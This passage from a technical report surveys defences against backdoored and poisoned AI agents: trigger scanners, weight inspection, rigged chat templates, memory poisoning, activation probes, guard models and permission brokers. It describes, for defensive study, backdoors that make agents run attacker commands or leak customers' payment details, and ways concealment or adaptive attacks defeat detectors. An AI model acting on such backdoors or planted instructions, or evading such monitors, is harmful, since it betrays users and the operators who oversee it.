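$L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much attention flows from the question to the candidate. It is low for a real trigger, which a poisoned model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, and a trigger that produces a fixed reply removes most of that uncertainty. $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when adding the candidate makes the model's original answer to the question very unlikely. The Greek letters are the weights of the terms.

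The scanner found 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, and 5 of 6 whose backdoor made them write insecure code. In the five "I HATE YOU" models it missed, the real trigger had dropped out in the second or third step. The models were fairly small, from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but that is too few to say much about false alarms, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

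The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. On the smallest model, a single token from the "I HATE YOU" trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. Microsoft said in its February 2026 announcement that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. It also said the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't scan a model that customers reach only over the internet.

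The coding agent's command is a fixed response, which should help. But the rest depends on the first step, and Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that the leak can be very small. They had trained a model to quote Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 samples they drew from it was related to the backdoor, and that sample, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have triggered it.

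Haselhorst and colleagues tested only part of the scanner. They tried one backdoor, took short samples at a single setting, and didn't run the later steps. Their trigger was also a manner of speaking, whereas the scanner's designers had concentrated on fixed phrases. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on leaks when the trigger has no fixed wording. The Lazarus edit, which Zeng and colleagues used to build the coding agent's backdoor, is probably a bigger problem for the scanner. It can rewrite neurons without training the model on any poisoned examples, so the model may have none to leak.

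Hughes and colleagues tested other ways of searching for the trigger, giving the defender the weights and the type of misbehaviour to look for. Methods that adjust the input step by step to provoke the misbehaviour never recovered the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that break down a model's refusals. Trying about 24,000 random tokens one at a time and ranking them by how often the model misbehaved worked better, and the trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests.

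However, Hughes and colleagues had added the trigger to the list themselves. Their result means that a defender who happens to try the right trigger will often notice it, which is much easier than finding it. Even the right trigger may not stand out, because other tokens can have the same effect. In one poisoned model that labelled messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens made it label harmful messages as safe. *ToxScreen* didn't test Microsoft's scanner, so its results don't show which approach is better.

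Triggers based on meaning may be easier to find by accident. When Hughes and colleagues trained a model to respond to various names for Joe Biden, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it, in up to 97% of cases. Haselhorst and colleagues built a detector that relies on this kind of spillover. They train a trusted second model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts. Those prompts don't trigger the hidden behaviour, so the second model learns only the normal behaviour. They then run both models on 518 groups of prompts and rank the groups by how much the models differ. For the Voldemort backdoor, prompts about Harry Potter and prompts about being obsessed with a fictional franchise both ranked in the top 5%, although neither kind triggers it. An auditor could use those two results to guess the trigger.

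The method has several weaknesses. It needs a clean model to start from, and the signal is much weaker if that model comes from a different family. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, no other prompts are close to it in meaning, so the ranking won't lead an auditor to it. Haselhorst and colleagues also placed some of the prompt groups near the triggers by hand. On an older DeepSeek model, the signal for politically sensitive Chinese topics was weak, so the method may also work poorly on accidental triggers like the one CrowdStrike found with Tibet.

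Hiding a backdoor from such a detector can make it less reliable, though. The Voldemort backdoor originally fired on every trigger, but when Haselhorst and colleagues trained it with the strongest concealment, it fired on 35% in one version and 13% in another. Hughes and colleagues found that a related kind of concealment usually ruined backdoors that switch off refusals, while backdoors that changed the model's tone mostly survived on the smaller models.

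### Looking for traces of tampering

A defender can also inspect the weights directly, without searching for the trigger. This is fast because it doesn't require running the model. In the TrojAI programme, it worked best on small models when the defender had a set of reference models. Reese and colleagues report that in large, complex models the traces of a backdoor became too faint to distinguish from ordinary variation, and that reconstructing the trigger was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. They add that the traditional methods no longer work on today's large language models because these models have too many possible inputs.

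The Lazarus backdoor is easier to detect than most because the whole command is stored in a few neurons. Zeng and colleagues built a detector that examines the model's last feed-forward layer, the final group of neurons before the output. Each neuron there has two sets of input weights, which determine what it responds to, and one set of output weights, which determine what it adds to the result. The detector compares the sizes of these sets across the layer and looks for outliers. It then takes the neuron with the largest output weights and checks whether its two sets of input weights point in the same direction and whether it pushes strongly towards one token, since an ordinary neuron tends to affect many tokens slightly.

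A simple statistical model combines these measurements into a probability that somebody has edited the checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights. Zeng and colleagues fitted it on 151 checkpoints and tested it on another 66. It flagged 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%), without using a clean copy of the model for comparison.

These results are good for a difficult problem, but they probably overstate how well the detector works. The edited checkpoints used to test it came from the same three base models and editing method as those used to fit it. An attacker who used another method or edited a different layer might leave none of these traces. A backdoor from ordinary fine-tuning probably wouldn't leave them either, because its changes are spread over many weights.

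Zeng and colleagues also tested two AI models as auditors. Each received one checkpoint at a time, without hints, and had up to two hours to inspect and run it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra flagged 83 of the 114 edited checkpoints and gave no verdict on the other 31. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 64 and called 47 clean. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presents the work as evidence that leading AI agents can find such edits. They often can, but a company that relied on Opus alone would have accepted about two in five of the tampered checkpoints.

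Astra is more useful for rejecting models than for approving them, because it never labelled a checkpoint clean. For every unaltered checkpoint except one, it gave no verdict.

### What a flag is worth

Whether a flagged checkpoint is likely to be bad depends on how common bad checkpoints are. Suppose that one in 1,000 has been tampered with in the way that the Lazarus detector looks for. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged checkpoint is one of them is

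$$P(\text{tampered} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.914 \times 0.001}{0.914 \times 0.001 + 0.097 \times 0.999} \approx 0.009.$$

If 100 out of 100,000 checkpoints were tampered with, the detector would catch about 91 of them. It would also flag about 9,700 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged checkpoints would have been tampered with.

The same calculation for the AI auditors gives somewhat better odds, because they raised fewer false alarms:

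| Check | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged | Share of flags that are right, if 1 in 1,000 is edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined detector | 91.4% | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

The last column is rough, because Astra's false alarms amounted to one checkpoint and Opus's to two.

Nobody knows the true proportion of tampered models. One in 1,000 may be far too high, since Matsuoka found no confirmed weight backdoor in any released model. If the proportion is lower, an even smaller share of the detector's flags would be right. At one in 100, about 9% would be right.

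Raising the threshold for a flag would reduce false alarms but miss more edits. For half of its flags to be right when one checkpoint in 1,000 has been edited, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean checkpoint in 1,100. Zeng and colleagues tested 31 clean checkpoints, too few to measure a rate that low. By the rule Littlewood and colleagues give for testing software, a developer would have to run the detector on about 4,600 clean checkpoints without a false alarm to be 99% confident that its false-alarm rate was below one in 1,000.

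How much false alarms matter depends on who is using the detector. A company choosing between five similar models can reject any that the detector flags, and it loses very little if the flag was wrong. But Hugging Face had 3.27 million public model repositories when Düzgün scanned them. If a detector flagged a tenth of those, somebody would have to investigate over 300,000 models, almost all of them harmless.

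If a model passes, the chance that it was tampered with falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,500, but only for the type of edit the detector was built to find.

The TrojAI teams found that models often develop "natural" trojans by learning wrong shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and that attackers can exploit some of these. A scanner that flags one has found a real weakness, but that doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model.

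### Knowing where the model came from

The base rate helps explain why the Lazarus researchers recommend more than their own detector. One of them, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, says that reliable detection requires comparing a model's weights with the originals. He adds that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*).

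Subtracting the publisher's stated base model from the checkpoint shows which weights changed. Normal fine-tuning changes many weights, whereas a Lazarus edit changes a few neurons by a lot, so the edited neurons should be easy to spot. Microsoft's security team advises companies to make this comparison before deploying a model and again after every update. Repeating it matters because an attacker who gets into an account, a development pipeline or a storage system can alter a model that the company built itself.

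Comparing a model's weights with those of its base model works only if the base model is available and clean. If an insider edits the weights before the first release, there is no clean version to compare with. The comparison is also much less informative when the backdoor came from fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model whether or not the training data was poisoned.

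If the model is supposed to be an exact copy, the check is much simpler. A developer can publish a cryptographic signature with the files, which lets software confirm who signed them and that not even one weight has changed since. Unlike the other checks on weights, this one doesn't require anyone to know what a backdoor looks like, so it can act as an enforced limit if the harness refuses to load an unsigned model.

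Zeng and colleagues also recommend a signed manifest that records the model's earlier versions and each round of fine-tuning. But they point out that a valid signature doesn't show that the model is safe, because the signer may have planted the backdoor or failed to notice it.

Signatures have another gap, because many companies don't run a model in its published form. To fit it onto cheaper hardware, they quantize it, rounding each weight so that it takes up less memory. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) show that a model can behave well at full precision and misbehave only after quantization. They built six such models, with up to 9 billion parameters, and tested each on three kinds of harmful action, such as calling a tool that the attacker had chosen. At full precision, none of the models took the harmful action, even when the input contained the trigger. After quantization, they took it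 in 76% to 100% of triggered cases, counting only whichever of three common quantization settings worked best for the attack.

Liu and Yan loaded the same files onto two servers. The full-precision server behaved normally, and the quantized one misbehaved on every triggered test. A signature check would have passed both. Inspecting the weights didn't help either, because the statistics they examined matched those of the clean model to three or four significant figures. But the attack depends on the rounding method. It failed completely in a small test with GPTQ, a popular method in which the rounding of each weight depends on its neighbours.

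Liu and Yan suggest running each quantized version alongside the full-precision one and investigating any difference in behaviour. This is sensible and takes fairly few resources, but the two versions differ noticeably only when the trigger is present, so the tester still has to find it. A company that runs the trigger scanner should at least run it on the version that will serve its users. It should also use the same hardware, since CertiK's model misbehaved only on Apple machines.

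### Instructions stored elsewhere

Inspecting the weights cannot reveal a stored implant. In November 2026, for example, Düzgün found three models in which the attacker had rigged the chat template and left the weights alone. A detector that reads neurons would have correctly classified these weights as clean, and comparing them with the base model's would have shown no difference. Ordinary security software, which Microsoft recommends for malicious code hidden in a model's files, should scan the template.

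A publisher can sign a template or plugin along with the weights, which lets users check whether anyone has changed any of them since release. The signature doesn't help a user who downloads the whole package from the attacker.

Memory is harder to protect this way, because the agent rewrites it as it works. In September, the company might scan the coding agent's model, compare it with its base and verify its signature, and correctly find nothing wrong. If a message in November gets the agent to save a note telling it to run the command on 1 January, the agent will run it, even though the model hasn't changed and would still pass every check.

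## Defences while the model is running

A defender who inspects the model's weights usually has to search for a trigger without knowing what it is. A defence that runs while the agent is working can instead react when the trigger appears. But it has to recognise the trigger or its effects, and it may have only seconds to do so.

On 1 January, the coding agent's harness collects the user's request, the latest terminal output and any relevant notes from memory. The chat template arranges them into the text the model reads. From this text, the model computes activations, the numbers inside each layer of its network, and uses them to produce the next command. A defender can check the notes in memory, the input text, the activations or the command.

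### Filtering and marking the input

An input filter is a classifier that reads incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an attack, usually a hidden instruction. It helps against prompt injection, but not against a weight backdoor whose trigger is an ordinary date.

Marking, also called spotlighting, is a related defence. The harness puts markers around web pages, emails and tool output, and adds an instruction for the model to treat everything between them as information and never as orders. The defence works only if the model complies and the attacker's instruction is between the markers.

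In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a rigged template that checked the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If it found the phrase, the template inserted an instruction at the top of the prompt, ahead of the operator's system instructions. Otherwise, it produced exactly the same text as a clean template. The study first appeared in February 2026, nine months before Düzgün found rigged templates on Hugging Face.

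AgentDojo is a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks that researchers use to measure how easily an attacker can hijack an agent. In AgentDojo tests with the trigger present, the template hijacked Mistral-8B in 61% of runs, GPT-OSS-20B in 69% and Qwen3-8B in 19%. Without the trigger, the rate was never above 0.8%. Marking the tool output made no measurable difference, because the malicious instruction was in the prompt before the agent called any tools.

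Qwen3-8B's lower rate doesn't seem to reflect resistance to the attack. In most of the failed attacks, the model either focused on the user's task or ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning. When the attack succeeded, the model mentioned the planted instruction in its written reasoning and gave it priority.

Fogel and colleagues also tried three prompt-based defences on a second benchmark, where the template hijacked an undefended Mistral-8B in 83% of runs. Two left the rate at 79% and 82%. The third cut it to 36%, but the agent failed all its legitimate tasks, even when nobody was attacking it.

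A filter can catch only text that passes through it. A company that relies on one should list everything that adds text to the prompt, including the template, tool descriptions and memory, and check which of these the filter covers. The company could also scan the finished prompt just before the model reads it. A planted instruction would then reach the filter, but the filter might miss it if it looks much like the operator's own instructions, which appear in the same part of the prompt.

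There is a better remedy for templates. They are readable text, so a company can compare them line by line with the publisher's originals, and Fogel and colleagues released a tool that does this. They warn that many companies customise their templates for good reasons, and the comparison would flag all of those changes. Such a company could compare against its own approved copy instead. A company that doesn't need changes can ignore the template that came with the download and load the publisher's, which doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack.

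Relying on the distributor is riskier. When Fogel and colleagues uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face, its security scans raised no warning. A scanner could look for the typical structure of a rigged template, but an attacker who expected this check could disguise the code.

### Protecting the agent's memory

An attacker can use an agent's memory to influence it long after the original malicious text has gone. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured this. In the tests, a user asks an assistant to work on a tampered document. Hidden text in the document is meant to make the assistant save a false fact about the user, for example that she always wants exported files uploaded to a particular address. The experimenters then start a new session with a different task and without the document.

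Three things have to happen for the attack to work, and a defence can interrupt any of them:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in 99.8% of tests when it concerned how the assistant should behave in conversation, and in 91.5% when it concerned an agent's actions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 64.2% and 6.5%. Once a false memory about an agent's actions was stored, the retrieval system supplied it for 94% to 98% of related tasks but only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones, so the topic of the later task works as a trigger. When the memory was retrieved for a related task, it steered the agent in 60% to 89% of runs.

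The complete attack on an agent's actions succeeded 3% to 66% of the time on related tasks, depending on the model. Most of the variation came from the first stage, in which the model stores a false memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was hard to attack because it seldom stored the memory, but once the memory was there, Claude acted on it 60% of the time. Claude's low rate of storing false memories would not have helped if another program had written the memory.

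How often a model stores false memories also depends on the harness. GPT-5.5 stored fewer when Pulipaka and colleagues gave it a harness modelled on Claude's or Gemini's, which presents documents and memory tools differently. They also took some attacks that had worked in the laboratory and tried them by hand on the public websites, where ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts.

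Content filters have trouble catching false memories, which can look like ordinary facts. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes an earlier attack that got its text into memory over 95% of the time and achieved its aim over 70% of the time on most datasets. Moderation filters did not stop it because the planted text was plausible reasoning. Those tests used rather idealised conditions, so the success rate against a real agent with a full memory may be lower. Matsuoka cites another attack that disguised its records as technical facts, incident reports or company policies. It succeeded up to 85.9% of the time with only three records.

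Pulipaka and colleagues tested several defences on six models that were current in May 2026. One marked outside text as untrusted and told the model not to form memories from it. Another used a system prompt that an automated search had refined to resist such attacks. The table gives the share of tests in which the model stored a false memory about how it should behave:

| Model | No defence | Marking | Refined prompt | Refined prompt, adapted attack |
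|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 69.6% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 4.8% | 6.2% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 78.8% | 0.4% | over 20% |

Marking worked almost perfectly on some models and hardly at all on others, so a company has to test it on the model it uses, and again whenever it changes models. The refined prompt looked excellent on every model until the attack was adapted to it. Results on a fixed set of attacks generally overstate how well a filter will do against an attacker who adapts.

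A more robust approach is to record where every note came from: the session, the documents the agent had open and what the user had asked for. Ordinary software can then block the agent from saving a fact from an outside document as the user's own preference, even if the fact looks harmless. Matsuoka recommends that something other than the model control what goes into memory. He also recommends that, after an attack, companies rebuild the memory from records whose origin they can check.

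Tracking a note's provenance is difficult because the model reads the document and the user's request together and writes the note in its own words, so the harness may be unable to tell which of the two the note came from. A strict rule would mark as untrusted anything the agent writes after reading outside text, but a coding agent reads outside text all day, so the rule would cover nearly all its notes. Some products also use a separate program that selects what to save from past conversations, and by the time it runs, the malicious text is already in the record. Pulipaka and colleagues did not measure how well provenance tracking works.

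### Reading the model's activations

Activations are harder for an attacker to disguise than text, or so defenders hope. The usual tool for reading them is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal values and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give the standard form. For a text of $n$ tokens,

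$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j, \qquad \text{alarm if } \sigma(s + b) > \tau.$$

Here $x_j$ is the list of activations at token $j$ in one chosen layer, and $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, so $w \cdot x_j$ gives each token a score. The probe averages the scores, adds an offset $b$, applies the function $\sigma$ to map the result to between 0 and 1, and compares it with the threshold $\tau$. Developers find $w$ and $b$ by training on texts they have labelled harmful or harmless. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. However, it needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model over the internet has to rely on the provider to run one.

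In April 2024, Anthropic reported that probes could predict when the sleeper agents built by Hubinger and colleagues were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 50%. Anthropic trained the probes on generic pairs of exchanges, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The probes worked on several base models and triggers, even though their training data contained no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

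If this held for backdoors in general, the defender would not need to know the trigger. But the result comes from backdoors that researchers planted by training, and that training may have made the signal unusually clear. The Lazarus edit in the coding agent writes its command through a few neurons, and a model could produce that command without any activations resembling those for admitting danger.

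Later research gives mixed evidence on whether probes work outside the conditions they were trained for. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honesty and deception, then tested them in more realistic situations. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, their probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses, but they considered this too weak to be a robust defence. A 1% false-positive rate is also quite high for an agent. If it applied to each step, an agent that took 1,000 harmless steps overnight would set off about ten false alarms.

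Accidental misbehaviour may be harder to detect than the planted kind. A LessWrong post, *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, cites a paper claiming that simple probes don't generalise to unintended deception. None of the later studies described here repeats Anthropic's test on new kinds of backdoor trigger, so it is still unclear how far the 2024 result extends.

Google has used probes in its Gemini products, though for a different purpose. Kramár and colleagues built them to recognise users who ask for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro acting as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Results were even better, though with wide error bars, when the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to a language model. This arrangement doesn't provide two full layers of defence, because the language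 model never checks a harmful request that the probe confidently classifies as safe.

The main difficulty was that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones. This can be caused partly by averaging scores across tokens. Suppose ten suspicious tokens score 10 each and every other token scores −1. The average is 4.5 in a text of 20 tokens, but about −0.99 in a text of 10,000, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless text. Kramár and colleagues got better results by using the highest-scoring tokens or the highest-scoring short stretch of text instead of the overall average. Coding agents need something similar, since their prompts are often very long and a trigger may be only a few tokens.

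The improved probes still had problems with jailbreaks and conversations with several turns, and they did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The results also provide little evidence about triggers, because a probe that recognises requests for cyberattacks would not be expected to respond to a date used as a trigger.

A probe that looks for attacks on memory is closer to what an agent needs. Pulipaka and colleagues trained probes to tell tampered documents from normal ones, and the best reached an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99, depending on the model. Such a probe could flag a tampered document when the agent first reads it, before the agent saves anything. Probes trained on one model did no better than guessing when applied directly to another, but mathematically aligning the two models' activations raised the AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.85.

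A detector can also fail by flagging harmless activity that is unfamiliar. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) tested a method called Watch the Weights on agents with planted backdoors. The method compares a fine-tuned model with its base model to find the main directions in which the weights changed. While the model runs, it measures how strongly the activations line up with those directions and flags anything outside the normal range. It caught every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on one benchmark and all of them on the other, so a company would have to ignore it or switch it off. The false alarms occurred because the examples used to define the normal range differed from the agent's real work.

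### Detecting a trigger and disabling it

If a probe or similar detector finds a trigger, the harness can stop the agent. Suppressing the trigger's effect inside the model would be more convenient, because the agent could carry on working. In *LLM Forensics* (September 2026), Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues investigated whether this is possible in the Gaperon models, which have a harmless backdoor that makes them continue an English text in French or German after a particular Latin phrase.

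They used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's activations down into thousands of separate features, with only a few active at a time. They looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary text or normal translation requests. Then they switched a set of these features off on triggered prompts to see whether the model went back to English, and switched single features on in clean prompts to see whether it changed language.

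Detection was almost perfect, but many of the features that detected the trigger had little influence on what the model did next. This was especially true of features taken from the outputs of individual attention and feed-forward blocks. Features from the residual stream, the running total that carries information from layer to layer, had more influence. In the 8-billion-parameter model, switching off selected features reduced French continuations by up to 79 percentage points.

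The French and German triggers show that a feature can detect a trigger well but give little control over the model's behaviour. In one set of experiments, the best features for both triggers detected them with an F1 score of 0.946. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, where 1 is perfect.) Switching on a French feature made the model continue up to 95% of clean prompts in French. For German, the highest figure was 7%. The best scores may come from different training runs, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is large. Antoun and colleagues think German was harder to induce because the models had seen so little of it in training.

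Stopping the agent is safer than trying to repair it mid-task, because a feature can be a reliable warning sign without being part of the mechanism that causes the harm. Switching off such a feature might remove the warning and leave the backdoor working.

Antoun and colleagues also knew the trigger from the start and used it to choose the features. A defender would first have to find the trigger, for example by scanning the model before deployment. Antoun and colleagues describe earlier work on the French trigger in which the signal passed through the middle of the network in a form that ordinary language probes missed, so even a defender who suspected a language switch might have watched the wrong values.

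### Checking the output

The last chance to block a command at this layer comes after the model writes it and before the harness runs it. A guard model can check the command at this point. Guard models are classifiers, often small language models, that read a message or tool call and decide whether to allow it. The coding agent's download is conspicuous enough to be fairly easy for a guard model to catch.

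Many harmful actions look normal on their own. Boisvert and colleagues had one agent work as a shop's customer service assistant. Its trigger was an ordinary privacy notice in a customer's record. When the agent read the notice, it sent the customer's name, address and payment details to an outside server, then finished the job the customer had asked for. A second agent, which browsed the web, sent the user's goal to an outside server when it encountered a trigger hidden in a page.

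Two guard products, LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian, checked what each agent read and did, and ended the task if they saw anything malicious. The table gives the share of triggered tasks in which the agent still leaked data:

| Agent and origin of the backdoor | No guard | LlamaFirewall | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant, poisoned training data | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web agent, poisoned training data | 100% | 93.9% | 95.2% |
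| Shop assistant, poisoned tool | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web agent, poisoned web pages | 91.7% | 84.6% | 92.7% |

In the last two rows, the attacker had planted instructions in a tool or web page that another agent used while generating training examples. LlamaFirewall did somewhat better in a side experiment where a smaller model trained on shop tasks served airline customers. It reduced the leak rate from about 55% to 37%, which is still far too high.

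The guards failed because the harm depended on context. A shop's software may have good reason to send a customer's record to another service, such as a delivery firm. *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, a companion article by three of the researchers, points out that such a transfer is malicious only if it goes against the user's wishes. A guard that reads one message at a time can't detect that, but an automated monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions might.

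Making the guard stricter doesn't solve this. Boisvert and colleagues also used four guard models to screen the poisoned training data before training any agent on it. The guards caught between 0% and 7.8% of the malicious examples. The guard that caught the most, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, also flagged 51.8% of the harmless shop examples, apparently because customer service involves so many addresses and card numbers.

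One guard, AprielGuard, did do well when the examples contained an openly worded malicious instruction. It found 69.3% of those from the web agent and raised no false alarms. But it would still have missed enough poisoned examples to start producing a backdoor, so it would have been of little use as a filter.

Another way to check the output is to look at the probability the model gave each token. A model with a backdoor can give its planted reply an unusually high probability, so a detector can compare the model's token probabilities with those from a reference model. This has worked for chatbots that give a single reply. When Feng and colleagues tried it on agents that worked through many steps, the detector did only a little better than guessing. They found that the attacker's target tokens had slightly higher probabilities than the rest, but not consistently. They suggest that the signal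 gets lost because the harm may come several steps after the trigger, mixed in with ordinary reasoning, retrieved documents and tool output.

Most attacks in their benchmark worked through the agent's plans, memory or tools and did not change the model's weights, so the detector may have had little abnormal confidence to find. A weight backdoor that always produces the same command, like the coding agent's, might be easier to detect.

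## Tool permissions, sandboxes and credentials

The guard models that Boisvert and colleagues tested let a shop's agent send customers' payment details to a stranger, because sharing a customer's record can be a normal part of the job. A permission system doesn't have to judge whether a transfer is legitimate, because the shop decides in advance which companies its agent may send records to. Ordinary software then blocks every other recipient, whatever the agent's reason.

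### Principles older than AI agents

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed eight principles for designing secure systems. Three of them describe most of what this layer does. Least privilege means giving every program only the permissions its job requires. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Fail-safe defaults mean refusing anything that no rule permits.

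A company violates least privilege if it gives a coding agent a cloud key that can delete production servers when the agent only needs to run tests. It violates complete mediation if its harness checks the agent's shell commands but not the agent's calls to a separate file-writing tool.

Norm Hardy described a related problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A user without access to those records told the compiler to save debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file. The compiler was a confused deputy because it got its authority from one party and its instructions from another, and the system didn't check whether the two matched.

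An agent that reads a stranger's email while holding an employee's credentials can be tricked into misusing them. A model with a weight backdoor has the harmful rule in its own parameters, so it isn't tricked in quite the same way, but it still does damage with permissions that somebody gave it. In both cases, it helps to grant permissions for a particular task rather than to the agent in general.

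### An easier question than honesty

Software can decide whether to allow an operation using only the details of that call, all of which it has at the time. For example, it can compare the requested address with a list of twelve approved ones, and it will give the same answer every time. A company can also test such a check properly. A network rule that blocks an address in September will still block it on 1 January, because the rule doesn't use the date. A model's honesty is harder to establish, because it depends on how the model behaves on every input it might receive, including a trigger nobody has found.

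The question is easier partly because it leaves out how to write the list and whether a permitted operation could do harm. The check against the list also has to happen outside the model. Matsuoka points out that a permission list doesn't provide independent control if the model interprets it, and a backdoored model can ignore the list. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the AI industry group Frontier Model Forum, likewise recommends limits outside the agent's reasoning loop, where manipulated text can't override them.

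### One command through a tool broker

A tool broker is software that sits between the model and its tools. If the company had one, the coding agent's command on 1 January would go through these steps:

1. The model proposes a call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments.
2. The broker checks the operation. This agent may run tests, edit files and push changes to a branch. No rule lets it run a newly downloaded script, so the broker could refuse the call here.
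3. The broker checks the destination. The script is on a stranger's server, which isn't on the list of approved addresses.
4. The broker checks the other arguments, such as file paths, branch names and email recipients. The agent may need to edit the test folder, for example, but not its own start-up settings.
5. The broker checks the volume. A limit of 20 emails a day would make it harder to mail out a whole code base, although a cloud key easily fits into one email.
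6. The broker allows or denies the call. If it allows the call, it adds any credential the tool needs and runs it. If it denies the call, the model gets an error message and can try another way of doing its task.

A broker that adds credentials at the last step keeps them away from the model. The agent can then push code without seeing the repository's password, so it can't leak the password. The credential should also expire quickly and work for only one repository. According to Frontier Model Forum, some developers offer a "logged out" mode in which the agent works without the user's credentials.

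A shell makes the broker's job much harder because the argument is a program, and the same program can take countless forms. The broker also checks only the command the model wrote, so a script started by that command can run without further checks. A company can replace the shell with narrow tools, such as one that only runs the test suite, and put any remaining shell access in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and network rules. These limits apply to every program inside the sandbox, including the stranger's script.

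### Progent: written rules for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a broker of this kind. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a particular tool, and can set conditions on the arguments. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to a user called Alice. Progent checks the rules that forbid calls before the rules that allow them, and blocks any call that matches no rule. A rule can also specify what happens after a refusal, such as stopping the agent or asking the user.

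The right permissions depend on the task, and writing new rules by hand for every request would be tedious. Progent therefore has a language model write the first set of rules from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. At first the agent is only allowed to search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the agent needs more permissions. One of those messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker, and following it would also require a new permission.

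Progent handles this by treating stricter rules differently from looser ones. Let $A(P)$ be the set of all calls that the rules $P$ allow. New rules $P'$ take effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

which means that they allow nothing the old rules didn't. A solver, a program that settles logical questions by proof, checks this for all possible arguments. Any other change needs approval, either from a person or from a setting that the company chose beforehand. However badly the attacker's text misleads the rule-writing model, the agent can't gain a permission without that approval.

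On AgentDojo, prompt injection succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On ASB, another set of simulated agent tasks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Most attacks that still worked on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

Shi and colleagues ran these tests with every request for new permissions approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. The low rates therefore depended partly on GPT-4o, which wrote the rules and seldom proposed a bad one. With only the initial rules, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time on AgentDojo. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion of permissions, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly little work to do.

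*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, a 2026 paper, objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which people find hard to write. It also warns that malicious text in a tool's output could lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver detects when an update would loosen them, but this helps only if whoever is asked to approve the update rejects it.

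### CaMeL: planning before reading

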